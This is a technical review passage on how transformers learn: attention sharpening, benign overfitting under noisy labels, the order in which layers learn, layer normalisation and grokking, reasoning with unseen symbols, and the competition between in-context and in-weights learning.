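Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, examined why attention can stop improving early in training. They trained one-layer models on sequences that mixed informative tokens with tokens common to all classes. Some models predicted correctly while giving the informative tokens little attention. To find out why, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the attention on informative tokens and trained only the output side. With separate value and output matrices, the loss fell almost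 to zero even when these tokens had just 20% of the attention, so giving them more could soon lower the loss only slightly.

When Vashisht and Ramaswamy merged the two matrices into one, the loss fell more slowly and the incentive to sharpen attention lasted longer. A higher learning rate for queries and keys also sharpened attention, with about the same accuracy. But Agarwal and colleagues reached sharp attention sooner with a higher learning rate for the values. Both findings can hold because Agarwal and colleagues compared how quickly attention sharpened, while Vashisht and Ramaswamy compared models that had reached a similar loss.

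### How attention fits a wrong label

A wrong label reverses the sign of every token's usefulness, so the same gradient rule then moves attention away from the right token. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, analysed when this damages predictions on new data. Their inputs belong to one of two classes, each with its own signal vector of length ‖μ‖. Every token is a vector of d numbers with random noise of variance σ² in each entry. The tokens differ in what they contain besides noise:

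- The relevant token contains the correct class's signal at full strength.
- One confusing token contains the opposite class's signal, scaled down by a small factor ρ.
- Other weakly relevant tokens contain the correct class's signal, also scaled down by ρ.
- The remaining tokens contain only noise.

Sakamoto and Sato reverse a share η of the training labels. They fix the output layer in advance, so only attention can adapt. If ρ is 0.1 and we ignore the noise, the relevant token has usefulness 1 under a correct label and the confusing token has usefulness −0.1. Under a wrong label, these values become −1 and 0.1, so only the confusing token supports the label.

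On a mislabelled example, training that fits the label first lowers the weight of the relevant token, then moves attention to the confusing token. The rate of the second step is smaller by the factor ρ because the confusing token helps so little. To do this without changing which token it attends to on correctly labelled examples, the layer has to memorise the noise in individual training inputs. New inputs contain different noise, so the memorised patterns need not affect them.

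Which examples have the most influence depends on more than the share of wrong labels. With two tokens, the gradient is s₁(1 − s₁)(g₁ − g₂), which becomes small as s₁ approaches 0 or 1. Correctly labelled examples that the layer has already fitted therefore contribute little, and a few mislabelled ones could dominate an update. Sakamoto and Sato's proof has to follow the attention weights on both kinds of example throughout training.

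### No overfitting, harmless overfitting and harmful overfitting

The outcome depends on the number of training examples, n, and the signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d).

If n × SNR² is large, the class signal outweighs the memorised noise. At some point in training, the layer fits all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones, and it classifies new inputs accurately. If n × SNR² is small but the signal is still strong enough, the layer fits every label, including the wrong ones, but also eventually classifies new inputs accurately, which researchers call benign overfitting.

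Sakamoto and Sato expect overfitting to become harmful when the signal is weaker still, with SNR² far below 1/√d, because random overlaps between noise vectors then outweigh the signal. Their proof of benign overfitting requires SNR² to be at least of order d^(−1/4), and the theory does not settle what happens between these levels.

They tested all three cases with 20 training examples, eight tokens per input and 20% wrong labels.

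| Outcome | d | ‖μ‖ | n × SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overfitting | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Harmless overfitting | 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmful overfitting | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The training accuracy of 0.80 equals the share of correct labels. In the harmful case, attention sometimes selected pure-noise tokens that happened to fit a wrong label. The order of the outcomes agrees with the theory, but the harmless case has a product of 4, which is not small. The theorem describes limits, so it doesn't determine where the boundaries lie for 20 examples.

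The analysis also predicts that, when n × SNR² is small, the layer can fit the training labels long before it classifies new inputs accurately, a pattern called grokking. The time needed to reach that accuracy includes a factor of order e^(1/(n × SNR²)). Reducing n × SNR² from 0.2 to 0.1 raises this factor from about 150 to about 22,000.

Sakamoto and Sato took pretrained image and text models, reset the last attention layer and trained only that layer on real data with 10% of the labels wrong. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the training loss stayed at or below 0.03 and test accuracy rose from 88.5% with 20 examples to 91.4% with 1,000, which resembles harmless overfitting. On the news dataset AG-news, the training loss was near zero at every training-set size, but test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6% as the number of examples grew. More examples usually help, so this fall suggests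 that the additional wrong labels did harm. They could not set the signal-to-noise ratio in these models, so the match with the three cases is approximate.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs altered to mislead it. It bounds the error on both ordinary and altered test inputs, again under a condition on n × SNR².

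Benign overfitting gives no protection against a shortcut, which, unlike memorised noise, recurs in new inputs.

### The output layer usually learns first

Sakamoto and Sato's fixed output layer gives attention a signal from the start about which tokens are useful. A network trained from scratch also has to learn which tokens are useful. If all tokens are equally useful to an untrained output layer, every g_j − z is zero and attention doesn't change.

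*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies this problem with a one-layer model that decides whether a string contains a particular symbol, learning which symbol from labelled examples. The paper proves that if training begins with one gradient step on attention, starting from equal weights, the model fails for at least one target symbol, however long the output layer is trained afterwards. Training succeeds for every symbol if it takes a step on the output layer first, then one on attention, and then trains the output layer further.

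They compared these schedules on several tasks. The three shown here use an alphabet of 50 symbols, and the third requires the induction rule. The figures are mean test accuracies over 50 runs from random starting weights.

| What they trained | String contains one symbol | String contains both of two symbols | Predict what followed earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
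| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The two-symbol task is an exception, since training only attention works about as well there as the three-part schedule. Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads for this task and suggest that the random output weights of some heads already favoured a target symbol. The order of learning may therefore matter less in models with many heads.

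*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives the same order for early training on ordinary text, using attention-only transformers with very small starting weights. After t steps with learning rate η, the output matrix has changed in proportion to tη, the value matrices roughly in proportion to (tη)²/2, and the key-query matrices roughly in proportion to (tη)⁴/8. If tη is 0.05, these factors are 0.05, 0.00125 and 0.0000008. At this stage, the output matrix mostly records which word tends to follow which.

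Together these results suggest one way attention could strengthen a shortcut. If the output layer learns a shortcut before the intended rule, the shortcut's tokens become useful first, and the gradient then moves attention towards them. Neither paper tests this, because their experiments do not set a shortcut against an intended rule.

### Where layer normalisation helps and where it hurts

Concentrated attention can also be a problem when the answer depends on several tokens. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They varied the position of layer normalisation, which rescales a vector's entries to mean 0 and variance 1, usually before applying a learned adjustment.

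Normalising only the inputs to the feedforward layer, which processes the output of attention, made the model generalise fastest. Normalising the inputs to both attention and the feedforward layer was second fastest, and normalising only the inputs to attention was slightly faster than no normalisation. Within attention, normalising only the value inputs made generalisation much faster, but normalising only the query and key inputs prevented it within 10,000 epochs. Normalising only the query and key inputs also made attention more concentrated, which the researchers think kept the model from combining the two numbers.

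They attribute the benefit in the feedforward layer to a shortcut based on the length of its input vectors. At each training step, they measured the loss again after setting these lengths to 1. This raised the loss sharply while the unnormalised model was memorising its training examples, so the model depended on the lengths. The increase shrank as the model began to generalise. Unlike the shortcuts defined earlier, this one fails even on held-out examples from the same distribution.

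The size of the effect depends on the training setup. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026), a transformer trained on a similar task with modulus 97 began to generalise after 7,500 to 8,000 epochs with layer normalisation, but did not generalise within 100,000 epochs without it. A norm penalty, which discourages large vectors, reduced the delay to 4,200 epochs with normalisation and 14,500 without it. This supports the idea that vector length matters, although the experiment does not separate the positions that Singh and colleagues compared.

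Layer normalisation also affects whether larger transformers memorise mislabelled examples. Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, found that it mainly helps stable learning when it comes before each attention or feedforward layer, and mainly helps memorisation when it comes after.

### The same preference without attention

LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a two-layer network that also favours the shortcut, even though it has no attention. The intended rule is exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither of those inputs predicts the label alone, but the shortcut input does in all but a share λ of the examples.

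Early in training, the weights for the shortcut and for the XOR rule both grow by a roughly constant factor per step. The shortcut has a large head start because the additional push on the XOR weights is about √d times smaller, where d is the number of inputs. The network soon classifies most examples with a wide margin m, and the gradient from these examples then shrinks roughly like e^(−m). The XOR weights almost stop growing, even when there is enough data to learn the rule without the shortcut. The cues compete here because the shortcut has already removed most of the loss, unlike in softmax attention, where their weights must sum to 1.

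If λ stays constant as d grows, the gradient from the exceptions eventually stops the shortcut from growing. In a simplified model with one neuron, growth stops when the margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), or 2.2 for λ = 0.1. The XOR weights then grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 for λ = 0.1 and 0.09 for λ = 0.01. In simulations with enough exceptions, several neurons began to learn the XOR rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

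## Applying a rule to symbols never seen in training

A network can score almost perfectly on ordinary held-out data and still fail when familiar symbols appear in a new arrangement. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 LSTM translation models with attention, differing only in random seed, to rewrite strings of symbols. Each of the 40 input symbols had its own set of output symbols, and the model had to replace every input symbol with three symbols from its set. Training strings were 5 to 10 symbols long and never repeated a symbol.

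| Test strings | Mean accuracy | Worst seed | Best seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training strings | 99.85% | 99.73% | 99.88% |
| With repeated symbols | 86.67% | 45.70% | 99.85% |
| 1 to 4 symbols long | 64.36% | 32.80% | 96.35% |
| 11 to 15 symbols long | 32.09% | 0.15% | 97.60% |

The seed with the highest accuracy on long strings had the lowest on repeated symbols, and across all seeds the two accuracies had a correlation of −0.71. These differences did not show up on the ordinary test set. The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

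Every symbol in these tests had appeared in training, so a model could still use what it had learned about each one. A stricter test replaces them with symbols the model has never seen.

### Template tasks

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) defines a template as a string that contains placeholders. Replacing each placeholder with a symbol gives an example, and different placeholders must receive different symbols. The simplest task has two templates, αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1. If the training symbols are A and B, the training set is AA and BB, labelled +1, and AB and BA, labelled −1. The test strings might be CC and CD.

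The intended rule is to check whether the two symbols are the same. A lookup table of the training strings is a shortcut that gives the right answer for every string made from A and B but has no entry for CC. Testing on held-out symbols therefore distinguishes the table from the rule.

Templates can also describe small programs. One template sets α to 1 and β to −1, then prints α. Another prints β instead. The test programs use variable names that never occurred in training, so the model has to identify which variable the last line prints.

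### How attention compares two unfamiliar tokens

Training never adjusts the embedding of a symbol it never uses, so the embedding of C stays random. But C has the same random vector each time it appears, which is enough for a comparison.

Suppose an attention head at an end marker attends to the pair of symbols before it. The head's matrices are random, so each symbol gets an arbitrary score, but two copies of the same symbol get the same score. In the table, A scores 2, B scores 0, C scores −1 and D scores 0.5. We ignore the end marker's own weight and the effect of position on the scores.

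| Pair | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| AA (training) | 2, 2 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| AB (training) | 2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| CC (new) | −1, −1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| CD (new) | −1, 0.5 | 0.18, 0.82 |

The values also contain position vectors, so the head's output mixes the vectors for the first and second positions in these proportions. Later layers can learn from AA and AB that an even split means "same", and this rule also works for CC. A single head would be unreliable because two different symbols may happen to have similar scores, but such coincidences average out across many random heads.

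A fully connected network with a separate input for every symbol at every position cannot make this comparison. If the inputs for the unseen symbols C and D are swapped in the second position only, CC becomes CD, but the training data and the distribution of the random starting weights stay the same. The trained network's answers to CC and CD therefore have the same distribution. Boix-Adserà and colleagues use a symmetry of this kind to prove that these networks fail on unseen symbols, however much data they train on. The argument does not apply to a transformer, because it uses the same embedding for a symbol in both positions.

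### How much data the theorem requires

The main theorem covers tasks with numerical labels, in which no string fits two templates. It analyses an infinitely wide one-layer transformer in which training changes only the final layer. For any string that fits a template, including one made of new symbols, the error is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). Here n is the number of training examples, and the constants C and c depend on the task and the model settings. The data diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability with which any one symbol fills a placeholder in a template. With m equally common symbols, a given symbol appears in an αβ string with probability 2/m, so ρ = m/2. Halving both terms takes four times as many examples and four times as many symbols.

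If the set of training symbols stays fixed, more examples reduce only the first term. Similarly, in Kawata and colleagues' trigger task, more sequences with the same gaps did not remove the positional shortcut. But the formula here is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that a model trained on few symbols must fail. Its constants are also unspecified, so it cannot predict how many examples a particular task needs.

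Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that two-layer transformers performed better on new variable names as the training set grew, but even the two-template program task needed many examples. They drew n examples from an alphabet of n symbols, so the number of examples and the variety of symbols increased together, and the experiment does not separate their effects. They also chose the best training epoch using a validation set of unseen symbols, which gave them information that an ordinary validation set would not. Training only the final layer also worked, as the theory predicts, but took more examples and epochs than training the whole network.

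### When the answer is itself a symbol

With numerical labels, the network only has to identify the template, because the output for "same" does not depend on the symbol. In next-token prediction, the correct answer can be a symbol that never appeared in training. In the simplest case, copying, the model learns to answer A with A and B with B, and is then tested on whether it answers D, an unseen symbol, with D.

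The input has only one token, so its attention weight is always 1 and the output depends on the product of the value and output matrices. Early in training, this product changes mainly by adding multiples of w_x w_xᵀ for each training symbol x, where w_x is the symbol's embedding. The effect on D's score when the input is D is then proportional to

Σ (w_x · w_D)².

If the embeddings are random vectors of length 1 with d entries, the squared dot product of two different symbols' embeddings averages 1/d. For an unseen symbol, the sum over 100 training symbols is about 0.78 when d = 128, but only 0.10 when d = 1,024. A training symbol's own term is 1 at either size. Embeddings with more entries therefore keep the symbols further apart, but less of what the model learns about A carries over to D.

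Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, as the embedding dimension d grows, the initial improvement in the loss on copying an unseen symbol shrinks to zero, even while the training loss falls. The proof covers only the start of training in an attention-only model. In their experiments, the problem persisted after full training, and copying got worse as the embedding dimension grew. The result does not imply that large language models cannot copy ordinary words, since they have trained on those words.

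### Two extra parameters per head

The remedy that Boix-Adserà and colleagues propose adds two trainable numbers, a and b, to each head:

- W_K W_Qᵀ becomes W_K W_Qᵀ + aI.
- W_V W_Oᵀ becomes W_V W_Oᵀ + bI.

Here W_K, W_Q, W_V and W_O are the key, query, value and output matrices, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The first change multiplies the dot product of two token embeddings by a number, a, and adds the result to their attention score. The dot product is large when the tokens are the same and usually close to zero when they differ. Because the same a applies to every symbol, a comparison learned from A and B also works for C.

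The second change adds b times the embedding of the attended token to the head's output, which raises that token's score as the answer. An induction head ends with the same copying step. In the example above, this raises D's score by b whatever the embedding size, so training on A and B directly helps with D. This connection copies the token from wherever the head attends, while an ordinary skip connection passes on only the token at the current position.

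These changes reduced the data needed for several template tasks by about a factor of ten. They also helped with ordinary text. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, adding the 288 extra parameters lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64.00 to 60.46 on the smaller WikiText-2 dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on WikiText-103.

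Training on text may produce similar heads without this change. Some heads in the pretrained GPT-2 already have the kind of strong diagonal that the aI term would give them. The pretrained model also learned a template task better than a randomly initialised model did. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest the diagonals may explain this advantage, but did not test this by removing them.

Other architectures change what attention passes on. The values in standard attention can carry cues tied to particular tokens. The Abstractor, introduced in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (2023), replaces the values with learned vectors that do not depend on the tokens' features, so its output describes only the relations between tokens. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) reports that the Abstractor learns relational patterns faster than a transformer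 and generalises them better out of distribution.

In the Abstractor, the attention scores serve as the relations. *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (2024) argues that the best criterion for selecting a token often differs from the relation the task requires, and its design computes the two separately. The aI term is narrower in purpose because it favours one relation, sameness.

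### Comparing symbols without attention

Networks without attention can also compare new symbols. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained fully connected networks on the same-or-different task and tested them on new symbols. They represented each symbol as a random vector, the same in both positions. This means C and D cannot be swapped in only one position without changing the input vectors, so the impossibility argument does not apply.

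How well the network applied the rule to unseen symbols depended on how much training changed its hidden layer. For large changes, an approximate formula gives about 97% accuracy after training on only five symbols. For very small changes, the number of training symbols needed may grow with the square of the vector's length.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) compares transformers with fully connected networks on another task. Each input gave an example of the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a new example. For example, the answer after "cat dog dog sun cup" is "cup".

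In Li and Webb's most biased training sets, each token appeared only in role A or only in role B. The third token alone revealed the pattern, so a model could memorise each token's role without comparing any tokens. To test for this shortcut, Li and Webb swapped the two groups' roles. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, both architectures did well on ordinary test data but poorly after the swap. With a much larger vocabulary, both generalised well, even though the third token still always revealed the pattern in training. This is probably because the shortcut requires a separate association for every token, whereas the comparison rule does not. The test put familiar tokens in new roles, so it does not show how the networks would handle new tokens.

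To test whether a model represents the pattern abstractly, Li and Webb swapped its average internal signals for ABA and ABB without changing the tokens. In transformers with a 100-token vocabulary, the swap changed the answer to the one for the other pattern in 5% of cases after training on two patterns, and in 95% after training on ten. They measured this when accuracy first reached 95%. With much longer training, the models trained on only two patterns also developed the abstract representation.

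In a comparison with 10,000 tokens, the transformer reached its highest accuracy after about 20,000 training steps and the fully connected network after about 40,000. The transformer also had more than five times as many parameters, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

### Abstract roles in language models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined how Llama3-70B solves the same kind of task. The model was 95% accurate after two examples made from randomly chosen English tokens. They found three groups of heads that work in sequence:

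- Heads in early layers compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one as A or B.
- Heads in middle layers use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
- Heads in later layers find the token that has this role in the new example.

Disabling any of these groups of heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all were gone. The middle group had little in common with ordinary induction heads, as the two scores had a correlation of only 0.13. The abstraction was imperfect, because the signals for the roles still contained some information about the particular tokens. The tokens came from the model's own vocabulary, so the experiment tested new combinations of them rather than unseen symbols.

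Memorisation is also less useful when tokens change meaning from one sequence to the next. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) trained small transformers on lists of facts such as "ab = c". The letters stood for elements of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two elements, and their meanings changed with each list. The transformers were nearly perfect on eight-element groups they had never trained on.

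However, the head that did most of the copying also supported a shortcut. When the model had to complete "ab =", this head copied the answer from an earlier "ab = c" if there was one. Otherwise it could copy from "ba = c", which is correct only if the order of the elements does not matter. More than 97% of the time, the head favoured the token it attended to, even when that token was wrong.

### Inferring a rule held out of training

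*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests whether a transformer can infer a missing rule, rather than apply a familiar rule to new symbols. The first experiment used rows of cells that are each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its neighbours. For one rule with eight possible input patterns, Gray excluded one pattern from the training loss wherever it occurred. The model still received indirect evidence about that pattern, because a wrong prediction there caused errors in later steps that did count towards the loss.

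In longer training runs covering six of the eight patterns, the transformer recovered the missing output in 47 of 60 runs. With a wider rule and 8 of 32 patterns hidden, accuracy on the hidden patterns depended on the training objective. Mean accuracy was 96.7% when the model trained on several steps and gradients could pass through its predictions, but 63.1% when it predicted only one step, about the same as always guessing the more common output. A convolutional network reached 100%, so attention was not essential.

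The second experiment used seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63. The model received five numbers, a, b, c, d and u. Applying one operation to a and b, and then another to the result and c, gives d. The model had to identify both operations and then apply the second to the first result and u. For example, if the numbers are 13, 6, 33, 43 and 5, the operations are XOR and OR, because 13 XOR 6 = 11 and 11 OR 33 = 43. The model should write 13 XOR 6 = 11 and then 11 OR 5 = 15.

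Gray trained models on 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of operations and tested them on the remaining pair, so the models had seen each operation but not that combination. The table gives mean accuracies over three seeds for four of the held-out pairs. LSHIFT and RSHIFT move a number's binary digits one place left and right, respectively.

| Held-out pair | Writing out the steps | Naming only the operations |
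|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2% | 29.1% |
| AND, then LSHIFT | 55.3% | 14.5% |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4% | 33.3% |
| RSHIFT, then XOR | 28.2% | 6.1% |

The transformer's accuracy averaged 41.8% across all 49 pairs, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%. A fully connected network scored 0% on every pair, but it worked from the raw numbers and did not write out the steps, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of attention. When XOR–OR was the held-out pair, disabling one of the transformer's attention heads reduced accuracy on that pair from 69% to 47%, but reduced accuracy on familiar pairs by only 1.7 percentage points.

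Gray attributes the low score for RSHIFT and XOR to a shortcut. RSHIFT discards the last binary digit, so 12 and 13 both become 6. A model could therefore fit the training examples with only an approximation of the operation, which may fail in a new combination. Accuracy on familiar pairs was between 88% and 94% whichever pair was left out of training, so testing only familiar pairs would not reveal the problem.

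Information loss cannot explain all the differences. AND and LSHIFT also discard information, but that pair reached 55.3%. Some of the hardest pairs combined similar operations, such as NAND and NOR, which Gray thinks are hard to distinguish using the training examples. The experiments also did not identify the approximate rule inside the model.

The training data contained enough information to find the missing combinations. Gray also tested a program that learned a table for each operation from the 48 familiar pairs and then tried every combination. It scored 99.8% on RSHIFT and XOR. Unlike the transformer, the program had a built-in assumption that an operation works the same way in every pair.

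## Using labels in the prompt or labels stored in the weights

In Todd and colleagues' algebra task, letters changed meaning from one list to the next, so a model could not store their values in its weights. If meanings stay fixed throughout training, a model can either read the answer from labelled examples in its input (in-context learning) or use an association that training has stored in its weights (in-weights learning). Both can give the right answer on every training sequence, but only in-context learning works for a class that never occurred in training.

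### Sequences of images and labels

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, which has 1,623 characters and 20 drawings of each. Each character is a class with a numeric label, which stays fixed during training in the standard experiments. A sequence consists of eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the model has to predict.

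Some of the training sequences are "bursty", meaning that the query's class occurs repeatedly among the examples (three times in this experiment). A second class also occurs three times, so the model cannot succeed by giving the most common label. In the non-bursty sequences, every image is drawn at random. With 1,600 classes, only about 0.5% of these sequences include an example of the query's class. Natural language is bursty too, since a rare word often occurs several times in one passage.

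In the table, A and B are training classes with the labels 17 and 42, and X and Y are new classes.

| Sequence | Labelled examples | Query | Answer from the context | Answer from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty training | A = 17 three times, B = 42 three times, two others | A | 17 | 17 |
| Non-bursty training | Eight random images, usually without A | A | Usually none | 17 |
| In-context test | X = 0 four times, Y = 1 four times | X | 0 | None |
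| In-weights test | Eight different training classes, without A | A | None | 17 |

In the in-context test, the labels 0 and 1 are assigned at random for each sequence, and only the model's outputs for those two labels are scored, so chance accuracy is 50%. In the in-weights test, chance accuracy is usually 1 in 1,600.

### Which training data favour the context

A higher share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. This makes sense, because only labels stored in the weights help on non-bursty sequences. With 90% bursty sequences, increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 also strengthened in-context learning, and rotating and mirroring the characters to make 12,800 classes strengthened it further.

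With more classes, each one appears less often in training, but this does not fully explain the effect. The model with 1,600 classes was much slower to store the labels even after the same number of appearances per class. In-context learning also became stronger when each class had several possible labels or more varied images. More varied images make both strategies harder, especially in-weights learning.

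In these experiments all classes were equally common, and no model was good at both strategies. Chan and colleagues (2022) then made some classes more common than others, using a Zipf distribution, in which the class of rank x has a probability proportional to 1/x^α. They used 12,800 classes and 90% bursty sequences:

- At α = 0, all classes are equally common, and the model learned only in context.
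- At α = 1, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of the draws, while the class ranked 10,000th comes up about once in 100,000 draws. The model stored the labels of the ten common classes and still learned new classes from the context.
- At α = 3, the three most common classes make up 97% of the draws, and the model lost in-context learning.

Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow α = 1, which may help explain why language models have both abilities. But the best value could differ under other training conditions. The model at α = 1 also did worse on the in-context test when it could choose from all labels, because it was less likely to give a label from the context. It never stored the labels of rare classes in its weights.

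### Recurrent networks on the same task

Chan and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks on data with 1,600 classes and 90% bursty sequences. They trained each architecture with 2 and 12 layers and 15 combinations of learning-rate settings, 90 runs in total. Only the transformers learned in context, while the recurrent networks never scored above chance. The recurrent networks were also no better than the transformers at in-weights learning, so a stronger bias toward stored answers does not explain their failure.

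The networks had the same depth and hidden size, but only roughly the same number of parameters. With 12 layers, the transformer had about 831,000 and the LSTM about 628,000. With two layers, the transformer had 332,000 and the LSTM 298,000.

In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained a different result with a GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM. The GRU followed the transformer's general trend, including the loss of in-context learning as the training set grew, but the task was much simpler.

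| | Chan and colleagues (2022) | Chan and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | LSTM or simple recurrent network, 2 or 12 layers | GRU, 1 layer |
| Inputs | Handwritten characters | Artificial vectors with varying noise |
| Number of classes | 1,600 | 10 |
| Labelled examples per sequence | 8 | 1 |
| In-context test | New classes with labels 0 and 1 | Training classes with changed labels |
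| Score from always copying the last label | 50% | 100% |
| Recurrent result | Chance | Similar trend to the transformer |

The GRU saw only one labelled example, so it could pass the in-context test by copying that example's label. This strategy would also be right in the 90% of training sequences with a relevant example. The LSTM had to keep several images and labels in a fixed-size state and then compare the images with a query that came last.

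This difference probably accounts for much of the disagreement. In the 2024 experiments, even the transformer failed to learn in context when only one of four examples was relevant, which suggests that finding the right example is the hard part. But the two papers also used different inputs, numbers of classes and networks, and the GRU experiments varied only the input noise. The papers therefore do not establish why one recurrent network succeeded and the others failed.

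### In-context learning can disappear

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of 12-layer transformer for up to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the 2022 experiments. They used 1,600 classes and made every training sequence bursty, so a model could solve the whole task from the context.

In-context accuracy rose, peaked some time after step 500,000, and then fell back towards chance, a pattern researchers call transience. Over the same period, in-weights accuracy slowly increased and the training loss kept falling, so the loss did not show that the model was losing an ability.

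More layers did not consistently prevent in-context learning from declining. More classes raised its peak and slowed its decline. A Zipf distribution with α = 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, but at α = 2 in-context learning never appeared. To isolate the effect of class count, Singh and colleagues (2023) compared two datasets of 256,000 images each. In-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with 12,800 classes of 20 images than with 1,600 classes of 160 images.

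The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights much as weight decay does. With a moderate penalty, in-context accuracy no longer declined during the experiment, and in-weights accuracy rose and then fell instead. This suggests that the in-context solution needs smaller weights. With a penalty above 0.0001, however, in-context learning faded again and in-weights learning never developed.

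The penalty did not prevent the decline when it covered only the attention layers, but it helped when it covered the feedforward layers or the network that processes the images. Other research has found stored facts in feedforward layers, so the penalty may work by making storage harder. With the penalty, models that kept in-context learning had little or no in-weights learning.

### Why stored answers can win in the end

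Training can replace reading labels from the context with recalling stored ones, even when reading the context already solves the task. Singh and colleagues (2023) suggested that this happens because the softmax gives every example some weight, so attention never matches the query perfectly. If the examples with the right label receive 99% of the attention and the model outputs this as its probability, the loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. A model with well-learned stored answers can reach a lower loss.

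Chan and colleagues (2024) analysed this competition in a simplified model with two predictors. One stores a separate answer for each input. The other averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. If k of the L labels in the context are wrong, the loss of the second predictor is at least

k(1 − Cε) / (k + (L − k)e^(2√B)) + (C − 1)ε.

Here C is the number of classes, B limits how sharply the predictor can distinguish inputs, and ε is a small probability that it gives to every label. This minimum does not fall with more training. The stored predictor can come within about

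((C − 1)/2) · ln N / N

of the lowest possible loss after N examples of the same input, and this gap shrinks towards zero.

With ten classes, five wrong labels out of eight, B = 1 and ε = 0.001, the context predictor's loss cannot fall below about 0.19. The formula for stored answers gives a loss of 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.12 after 200, so the stored predictor overtakes the context predictor somewhere between the two. If labels are always correct, the context predictor's lowest possible loss is zero.

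Rare classes take longer to reach this point, so in-context learning should last longer for them. Chan and colleagues (2024) tested this on Omniglot with 20 common and 1,603 rare classes. A common class appeared about as often in 200 training steps as a rare one did in 100,000. The transformer used stored answers for the common classes from the start. It learned the rare classes in context at first but later lost this ability.

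The argument implies that in-context learning can persist if it is as accurate as stored answers. It did persist through long training in an experiment with artificial inputs, no noise and one example that was always relevant. In a similar experiment on Omniglot with two examples, it declined after a few million steps but did not disappear.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) made the matching easier by using exactly the same image for the query and its example in the context. In-context learning then persisted in a small transformer and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one. This supports the idea that answers stored in the weights replace in-context learning because matching two different drawings of a character is imprecise.

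### Two strategies that share a circuit

Singh and colleagues (2025) also changed the understanding of what replaces in-context learning. They trained a two-layer transformer without feedforward layers on sequences of two labelled images and a query. Suppose image X has the label 24 in training and image Y has the label 25. One test swaps the labels, so the context reads X = 25, Y = 24, and the query is X. The model answers 25 if it learns from the context and 24 if it relies on its weights.

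Early in training, the transformer mostly gave the answer from the context, but by the end it gave the answer stored in its weights. If the right label was missing from the context, though, it performed barely above chance. It had learned to use stored associations to choose between the labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid "context-constrained in-weights learning".

The same second-layer heads carry out both strategies. They attend to one of the labels in the context and copy it to the output. What changes is the information that the first layer attaches to each label:

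- During in-context learning, first-layer heads attend to the previous token, as in an induction circuit, and the second layer matches the query with the image before each label.
- Later, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself. The second layer then finds the label that the query image had during training, whichever image it now follows.

To test this, the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network. This hardly changed the behaviour of versions from after the first stage of training, so the second layer could not have caused the switch. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the behaviour stopped changing.
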